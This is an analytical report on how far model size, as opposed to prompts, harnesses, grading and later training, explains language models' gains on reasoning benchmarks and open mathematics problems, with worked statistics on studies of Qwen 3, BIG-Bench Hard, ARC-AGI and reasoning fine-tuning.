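The spatial puzzles that Kaesberg and colleagues used also show how the answer format can change a growth curve. In each puzzle, the solver draws a path across a grid from start to finish while obeying rules, such as passing through certain dots or separating stones of different colours. In one version, the model writes out the whole path at once. In the other, called Spatial-Gym, it chooses one move at a time from a list of legal moves. The researchers gave the same 500 puzzles to four sizes of Qwen 3.

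In the step-by-step version, the share of puzzles solved rose with every increase in model size, from 2.6% at 0.6B to 10.6% at 32B. In the one-shot version, it rose to 12.6% at 14B and then dropped to 5.2% at 32B, below the 4B model's share. That 7.4-point drop is well outside the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points with 500 puzzles. Someone who saw only the one-shot results might conclude that spatial reasoning gets worse above 14B.

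Kaesberg and colleagues think the 32B model probably made more formatting errors, such as writing a path that isn't connected, but they don't report how many such errors models of each size made. The drop could also come from a difference in training. Alibaba trained the Qwen 3 models up to 14B by distillation from larger ones, while the 32B model went through its own reinforcement learning. This difference could have affected formatting, reasoning or both.

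The step-by-step version also skews the comparison, because it flattens the growth curve by helping weaker models and hurting the strongest ones. It prevented errors that caused over half of the failures in the one-shot version, and weaker models gained up to 5.4 points. The strongest models lost up to 5.6 points, with GPT-OSS 120B falling from 21.6% to 16.0%, perhaps because choosing one move at a time distracted them from planning the whole path.

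Part of the rise in the step-by-step version could also come from reaching the finish more often rather than following the rules better. Random moves reached the finish in 31% of puzzles and solved 2.4%, while a program that took the shortest path always finished and solved 6.4%. Dividing the share solved by the share finished adjusts for differences in how often each model finishes. Of the puzzles it finished, the 0.6B model solved about 6%, no better than the shortest-path program, while the 32B model solved about 18%. The larger model had learned something about the rules, unless the puzzles it finished were unusually easy.

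Reasoning length mattered at least as much as size. With its extended reasoning turned off, the 32B model solved 2.2% of the puzzles, about as many as random moves did.

### Answer length

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports an even larger effect of the prompt. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks, including GSM8K and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU. On 115 of the questions, models of up to 10B did better on average than models of 70B or more, while larger models did better on 715.

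Hakim then retested seven models on the 115 questions. With the standard prompt, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. When the prompt asked for a brief answer (under 50 words for mathematics problems), the large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78 and their score rose to 66.5%. The small models lost about 3 points, so the gap narrowed from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the GSM8K and MMLU questions, the large models moved ahead by 7.7 and 15.9 points respectively. Hakim concludes that large models are able to answer these questions but make errors because their responses are too long.

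The way Hakim selected the questions may have exaggerated this effect. If you pick the questions on which large models did worst, some will be included because of bad luck. The models always chose their most probable next token, so repeating the standard prompt would reproduce the same unlucky answers, while any change to the prompt could produce different ones. Scores on the selected questions should then move back towards the models' usual level, which was about 79% for the large models on the other questions. Asking for the answer alone, with no reasoning, also raised the large models' score, to 61.7%. Testing a reworded prompt of normal length would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity, but the three conditions did not include one.

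Grading could also explain part of the result. The standard multiple-choice prompt didn't ask for a letter, and the program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find one. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence. Responses were also limited to 512 tokens, which would have cut off some long answers. The program had correctly read 98.5% of the 200 responses Hakim checked, but errors could easily be more common among questions selected because large models seemed to fail them. On the selected questions from ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the large models trailed by 71 points with the standard prompt. Such a large gap on simple questions looks more like the result of misread answers than of poor science knowledge.

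It is also unclear which models counted as large. The paper says that eleven models had at least 70B parameters, but its list contains four, and the retest counted a 32B and a 67B model as large. The reversals rest on only 13 questions from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. The study is therefore weak evidence that large models overthink. It is better evidence that, on a selected set of questions, larger models can look worse than smaller ones with one prompt and grading program, and better with a different prompt.

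Zhang and colleagues ran into a milder version of the problem with GSM1k. The standard software limited each answer to 256 tokens, which cut off some models mid-reasoning, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000.

### Removing size from the correlation between tasks

Another way to separate size from ability is to fit a statistical model to existing scores. Kearns did this for 4,395 open language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The tasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them.

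All 19 tasks are multiple choice, with between 2 and 19 options, so the first step is to correct for guessing. If s is the score and c the share that guessing would get right, the corrected score is proportional to

log((s − c) / (1 − s))

With five options, a score of 60% is halfway between chance (20%) and a perfect score, so it becomes zero. This is the log-odds scale with its lower limit raised from 0% to chance.

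Kearns then fitted an S-curve to each task, relating scores to the log of parameter count. Size explained 12% of the variation in scores on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, and 52% on Ruin Names, which asks for the funniest small change to the name of a film or band. The other tasks fell in between. Subtracting each task's curve lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

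A simple calculation shows what this means. If size explains a share R² of the variation in each of two tasks, and what is left over correlates at r′, the tasks will correlate at

r = R² + (1 − R²)r′

With r = 0.64 and r′ = 0.48, R² is about 0.31, well within the range that Kearns found. Size then contributes 0.31 of the 0.64, or about half. The rest comes from other things that make a model good at many tasks at once, such as more training tokens, better data or later training. The calculation is approximate because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.

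Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size, and calls it illusory. The thesis's results support a weaker conclusion, because the strongest common pattern accounted for 62% of the variation across tasks before adjusting for size and still 49% afterwards.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that a few underlying capabilities each depend on log size and other influences. Each task score then reflects those capabilities plus an error specific to the task. In a conventional factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version that used the corrected scores but left out size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

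The three factors rise at different model sizes. The first, which covers simple counting and parsing, rises earliest. The second, which covers tasks such as logical deduction and sarcasm, rises later. The third, which covers problems that require tracking several changes in sequence, appears mostly in the largest models. This fits the view that size improves different kinds of reasoning at different rates, but a single ability applied to tasks of increasing difficulty could produce much the same order.

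Kearns also tested whether the model could predict scores on a task it hadn't seen. For each task, the model learned the capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lower-scoring 80% of language models to relate those capabilities to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The improvement over observational scaling laws was not significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's significance test did not account for both methods predicting the same tasks, but a paired test on the published errors still gives p ≈ 0.18. One task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference between the two methods.

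The large advantage of both methods over parameter count is more informative. A model's results on other tasks predict its performance on a new task much better than its size does, partly because the sample mixes many model families and parameter count ignores how many tokens each model trained on.

The sample also contains many variants of the same base models, which can make tasks look more closely related than they are. Kearns dropped only the 181 models with missing scores, while Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns makes no causal claim about size. The analysis can't separate reasoning from fitting to the benchmark, because all 19 tasks come from one public collection.

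### A sounder comparison

To separate general gains from benchmark-specific ones, researchers need matched public and fresh tests, several sizes of each family, and an analysis on the log-odds scale. For one family, they could fit

log-odds of a correct answer = q + a + b·s + c·F + d·s·F

Here q is how easy a question is compared with the rest of its test, and a is the smallest model's level on the public test. The variable s is the number of tenfold increases in size above the smallest model, and F is 1 for a fresh question and 0 for a public one. The growth per tenfold increase is b on the public test and b + d on the fresh one. If d, the size-by-test interaction, is close to zero, the gain from size carries over to the fresh test. If it is negative, some of the gain is specific to the public test.

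In the invented example from the beginning of this report, family A's log-odds rise between 7B and 70B by 1.79 on the public test and 1.76 on the fresh one, so d is −0.04. Family B's rise by 1.53 and 0.90, so d is −0.64, and only about 58% of its growth on the public test appears on the fresh one. With 1,200 questions in each test, the margin on d would be about 0.26, so B's interaction would be easy to detect, but one half as large would be barely detectable.

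Unlike the gap itself, the interaction d stays the same if the fresh questions are harder by the same amount for every model, because c absorbs the difference. But d would still be misleading if the fresh test separated strong models from weak ones less sharply, because scores on it would rise more slowly even without a leak. A model family trained before the public test existed can serve as a control, provided its models are good enough to score above the floor. Any interaction in that family must come from the tests themselves, so researchers can subtract it from the interaction in other families.

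Researchers should estimate d separately for each model family before averaging, since one family heavily fitted to the benchmarks could otherwise create a trend that the rest don't share. Using several pairs of tests would show whether a negative d is specific to one benchmark, and testing four or more model sizes would show whether the trend depends on a single model. Researchers who can train their own models could train two sizes on each of two amounts of text, which would separate the effect of parameter count from that of the amount of training data.

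Every model should get the same prompts on both tests, preferably in two answer formats, and several attempts at each question. Answers that are cut off by the length limit or that the grading program can't read should be counted separately, because treating them as wrong can change the curve's shape, as it may have done for Qwen 3.

A comparison can limit models of different sizes to the same number of tokens per answer or to the same amount of arithmetic. A 70B model does about ten times as much arithmetic per token as a 7B model, so under an equal arithmetic limit the 7B model could write about ten times as many tokens, enough to check its work or try several approaches. Equal token limits show what a larger model gains when both may reason for the same length, while equal arithmetic limits show whether the extra parameters help more than extra tokens would. The limits should also be generous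 enough that they don't cut off one size more often than another.

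## Whether models solve problems with no published answer, and what size contributes

GSM1k contains problems based on old ones, so a solver who knew the usual methods only had to apply them. An open problem in mathematics has no published answer, and often nobody knows which method would lead to one. A model that solves it can't have memorized the solution. By late 2026, AI models had solved hundreds of open problems, including two of the most famous in mathematics, so current models can solve new problems. It is much harder to determine how much of that ability comes from parameter count.

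### Two famous conjectures

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Two spaces match continuously if a map pairs their points one to one and is continuous in both directions, and they match smoothly if some such map also has derivatives everywhere in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth and reversible, but whose inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero because its tangent there is vertical. Two spaces may still match smoothly when one map fails, since another may work, so the model had to construct a space that matches the sphere continuously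 and prove that no map between them is smooth in both directions.

Mathematicians usually show that two spaces are not smoothly equivalent by comparing an invariant, a quantity that would be the same for both if they were equivalent. The main result has a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. That proof uses a count of objects called nonabelian monopoles to establish that at least one counterexample exists. It does not cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples.

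A second proof in the papers is better evidence of how unfamiliar the problem was. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that it follows a programme Morrison helped to develop, using constructions published with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich from 2022 on. The model therefore completed an approach that specialists had begun but had not managed to finish, which is closer to combining known steps than to inventing a method from nothing. This second proof has not yet been formalised in Lean, and the main result doesn't depend on it.

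Two weeks earlier, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading.

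A proof checker can mislead in roughly the way a benchmark can, for instance by accepting a proof of a statement that only looks like the right one. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the exported proof. This is a much stricter test than benchmark graders apply. The program that graded GSM1k, for example, took the last number in a response as the answer.

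The proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but, according to Anthropic, produced a related new result. Alpöge and a colleague examined that earlier work after Claude had done it. Alpöge seems to have had a larger part in the successful attempt, so a better model may not be the only reason it succeeded.

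### Attempts and computing time

OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on open problems allows a rough estimate of how often a model fails, which famous successes alone don't. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an unreleased model worked on about 4,000 problems, and the release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. The true rate could be higher or lower, because a family may cover several problems and a manuscript may solve only part of one.

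Publishing only the successes is less misleading for open problems than for benchmarks, because a correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed, while the best of twenty benchmark runs is partly luck. Selection still limits how far the result extends. A model that solves 9% of the open problems it tries can reason about new mathematics, but its developer may have chosen problems that looked approachable, and some problems stay open mainly because few people have tried them, though that isn't true of the Poincaré and Riemann conjectures.

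The published figures describe the computation used for answering. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved an earlier group of ten open problems, and the company estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 a problem. Thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that estimate and adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how large an advance Astra is over earlier models in mathematics.

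Neither figure shows how many parameters a model has. A small model that reasons for a long time can cost the same as a large one that reasons briefly, and the price per token also depends on hardware and profit.

### Private puzzles

Private tests can show steady progress, which open problems can't because they have no fixed difficulty and no score. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet devised to measure how well a system handles puzzles it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, places a system in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly.

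| Results published | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.03% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Fields Model, the winner | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 competition | Tufa Labs, the winner | 72.56% |
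| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 67 points in a year and that four teams passed 85%. All the winning programs can run offline, so the rise doesn't depend on access to a large commercial model. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting to each puzzle during the test. Leaked answers probably don't explain scores on private puzzles, but the teams had a year to prepare for that type of puzzle. Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent training on the test task, as the results on GPQA and MuSR suggested.

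The two September results are the most useful for the question of size because they are for the same model, with the same parameter count, run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep as it goes, and the run cost $26,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the score was 37 points higher with OpenAI's harness.

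That headline goes too far, because the harness accounts for the difference between the two scores but not for the 62.7% that the model reached without it. To find out how much the model contributed to the 99.9%, someone would have to run weaker models in OpenAI's harness. If a much smaller model also came close to 100%, the harness would account for most of the score.

### Why these results do not isolate size

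OpenAI credited the ten earlier solutions to Astra, but it has not named the model behind its October and December results or published that model's size. Even if the size were known, a comparison with earlier models would not isolate its effect. Newer models have usually also had different pretraining data and more reinforcement learning, and they spend longer on each answer. Any of these differences could let a newer model solve a problem that earlier ones could not.

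A useful comparison would give the same open problems to a smaller model from the same family, with the same later training, tools and human help. It would also need to give both models the same limit on computation, which would let the smaller one make many more attempts. Extra attempts help more on problems with a proof checker than on most tasks, because the checker can discard every wrong proof. If a model has a 1% chance of proving something in one attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A large model with a 20% chance per attempt would need only about five attempts to do as well. A list of solved problems therefore can't distinguish a large model from a small one that made many more attempts.

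Open problems also stop being new once someone publishes a solution. They can still be used to test models whose training data were fixed before then, but for later models they are contaminated, like other questions with published answers.

### Large gains at a fixed size

Changes other than an increase in size can raise a model's mathematics score by as much as many of the differences between large and small models. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 800 worked solutions and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 24.58% to 63.51%. (The second figure may contain a small error, because with 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the nearest possible scores are 63.33% and 63.75%.) The solutions came from QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, less than half Llama's size.

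The 800 examples probably taught Llama to reason at length, which let it use mathematics it already knew, rather than teaching it enough new mathematics to raise its score by 39 points. But AIME 2024 had been public for about ten months when Meta released Llama 3.3, so some of the gain could also come from better recall of problems and solutions seen in pretraining. The result shows how much a score can change without a change in model size, but the whole gain may not carry over to a later contest.

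Xiao and colleagues also raised scores without any training. Their method, SCALE, has the model split a problem into smaller steps and rate the difficulty of each from 0 to 1. The model answers steps below a threshold quickly, reasons at length about those above it, and passes each result on to the next step. They tested it with Qwen3-32B on AIME problems from two years.

| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
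|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 73.33% | 57.50% |
| SCALE | 82.92% | 71.25% |
| Gain | 9.59 points | 13.75 points |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The selective part of SCALE may not matter much for accuracy. An earlier method called InftyThink, which has the model reason in rounds and summarize between them, reached 70.00% on AIME 2025. Its main disadvantage was that it used more tokens, about 36,600 a problem compared with SCALE's 26,600. Much of the gain could therefore come from breaking up a long chain of reasoning sensibly.

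The gains on the two contests are almost equal in log-odds. If the extra reasoning mainly helped the model recall old problems, it should have helped more on the older contest. This is evidence that the gains came from reasoning, but only modest evidence, because 30 problems a year are too few to measure the gains precisely.

### Old contests and new ones

Open-weight families are better for studying size because their developers publish the parameter counts and anyone can run all the sizes under the same conditions. Competitions also supply new problems every year. LiveCodeBench, for example, records the date of each programming problem it collects, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after the model's release. The site MathArena tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place.

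The main complication is that one year's contest may be harder than the last. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 15.8 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. It might remember some of the older problems, which were public for longer, or the newer ones might simply have been harder. It might also be chance. Miller's example, in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. With eight attempts at each of 30 questions, the variance of a score is (1/12 + 1/48)/30, and the margin of error on the difference between two contests is

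1.96 × √(2 × (1/12 + 1/48)/30) ≈ 16 points

A drop of 15.8 points is just inside that margin. The 2025 contest also took place before Alibaba released Qwen3 that April, so the model's training data may include the contest problems.

Comparing several model sizes accounts for differences in contest difficulty better than comparing one model's scores on the old and new contests. A harder contest should lower every size's log-odds of a correct answer by about the same amount, so a bigger drop in the larger models would suggest that part of their lead on the old contest came from familiarity with it.

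AIME problems vary widely in difficulty, so a contest with a few more very hard problems could lower a strong model's score without affecting a weak model that would have missed them anyway. Combining several contests would reduce this effect and narrow the 16-point margin, which is wider than many of the differences between neighbouring model sizes.

### The same reasoning training at 8B and 14B

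In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what Qwen3 base models of different sizes learned from the same examples. They fine-tuned each model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested whether the training helped with other subjects. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and a program kept only those with correct answers. Each model went through the whole set eight times.

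Both models started as base models, which avoided the differences in later training between the released Qwen3 sizes. They then got identical later training, using only mathematics data. That data did not cover programming (tested by LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA) or broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after | 14B's lead before | 14B's lead after |
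|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.8% | 90.1% | 77.8% | 95.1% | 1.0 points | 5.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 47.7% | 14.7% | 66.0% | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 55.1% | 8.4 | 24.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.7% | 48.5% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.2% | 69.5% | 61.8% | 74.4% | 6.6 | 4.9 |

After training on mathematics, the 14B model's lead over the 8B model grew on four of the five tests. The difference was clearest in programming, where the 14B model gained 17.6 points and the 8B model gained 1.9. The exception was MMLU-Pro, where the 8B model gained slightly more. The pattern is the same in log-odds, so it isn't caused by scores being compressed near the ends of the scale.

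The programming result is also the most statistically secure. This version of LiveCodeBench has 511 problems, so if the models' results correlate at 0.5 from problem to problem, the margin of error on the change in the lead is about 6 points, compared with a change of 15.7 points. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so under the same assumption the margin is nearly 10 points, compared with a change of 10.4. Both margins are somewhat smaller because the models attempted each question several times.

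Meta found almost the reverse when it added GSM8K and MATH training questions to the pretraining of Llama 3. The 8B model improved, but the 405B model did not. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A very large model may already have the skills that grade-school problems require, so practice adds little. But neither Qwen base model reliably produces long reasoning before the training, and the larger one seems to make better use of it.

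Ren and colleagues found further support for this when they replaced the long reasoning with short step-by-step solutions to the same problems. After training on these, the 14B model's lead was 3.7 points on AIME 2024 and 8.5 on LiveCodeBench, hardly different from its lead before any training. The larger model therefore gained more from the long reasoning, not from the extra mathematics. The 8B model did about as well at programming with the short solutions (31.8%) as with the long ones (31.0%).

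They also replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training still helped on other tasks, and it helped the larger model more.

| Gain from training on Countdown | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.0 points | 27.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.4 | 3.6 |

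Training on Countdown doesn't teach competition mathematics, so this gain can't come from practice on similar questions. Ren and colleagues think the models picked up general habits, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. That is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out recall. All five tests were public before Alibaba released Qwen3, and the dispute over Qwen2.5 showed that training that teaches no mathematics can raise a model's score on a test it has already seen. If the 14B model remembered more of AIME 2024 than the 8B model did, longer reasoning could have given it more chances to retrieve the answers. Recall is less likely to explain gains on four different tests at once.

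### Size or general strength

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model's capability, not its parameter count, and their results for InternLM2.5-20B support this. The model is larger than both Qwen models but older and weaker. After the same mathematics training, it scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on LiveCodeBench, well below Qwen3-8B. Training on Countdown raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

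InternLM's results don't fit a simple rule about capability either. Its GPQA score rose by 20.5 points with the mathematics training, more than either Qwen model's. But the score began at 20.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably been failing to give answers in a usable form. If so, some of the gain came from learning to do that, as in the experiments on training for the test.

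The same training did little to improve scores among the study's weaker models, which included Qwen3 models as small as 1.7B, and sometimes lowered them, including in mathematics. These models also wrote longer responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models copied the length of the worked solutions without learning what the extra steps were for.

Another possibility is that the small models had not finished learning. In the larger models, scores on several tests fell early in training and then recovered, and responses grew very long before shortening again. After a single pass through the data, the 14B model had improved greatly at mathematics but gained little in programming and science, and it had got worse at following instructions. Someone who stopped training there would have concluded that it couldn't transfer what it had learned. If smaller models go through the same stages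 more slowly, the same amount of training will leave them at a worse stage. The worked solutions may also suit a 14B model better than a 1.7B one, since a 32B model wrote them.

The training schedule alone made as much difference as size. Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on the same 20,480 examples in two ways, each with 640 updates. With large batches and eight passes through the data, it scored 66.0% on AIME 2024. With small batches and one pass, it scored 48.0%, almost the same as the 8B model trained on the first schedule. On GPQA-Diamond, the one-pass version scored 46.8%, slightly below the 8B model. When they trained the model on programming problems instead of mathematics, it still scored 60.3% on AIME 2024.

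Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger base model also had more pretraining compute unless it trained on far fewer tokens. But the comparison controls for later training much better than most. Qwen3's base models are public, so anyone could train several sizes until each stops improving and test them on 2026 contests, whose questions the base models can't have seen.
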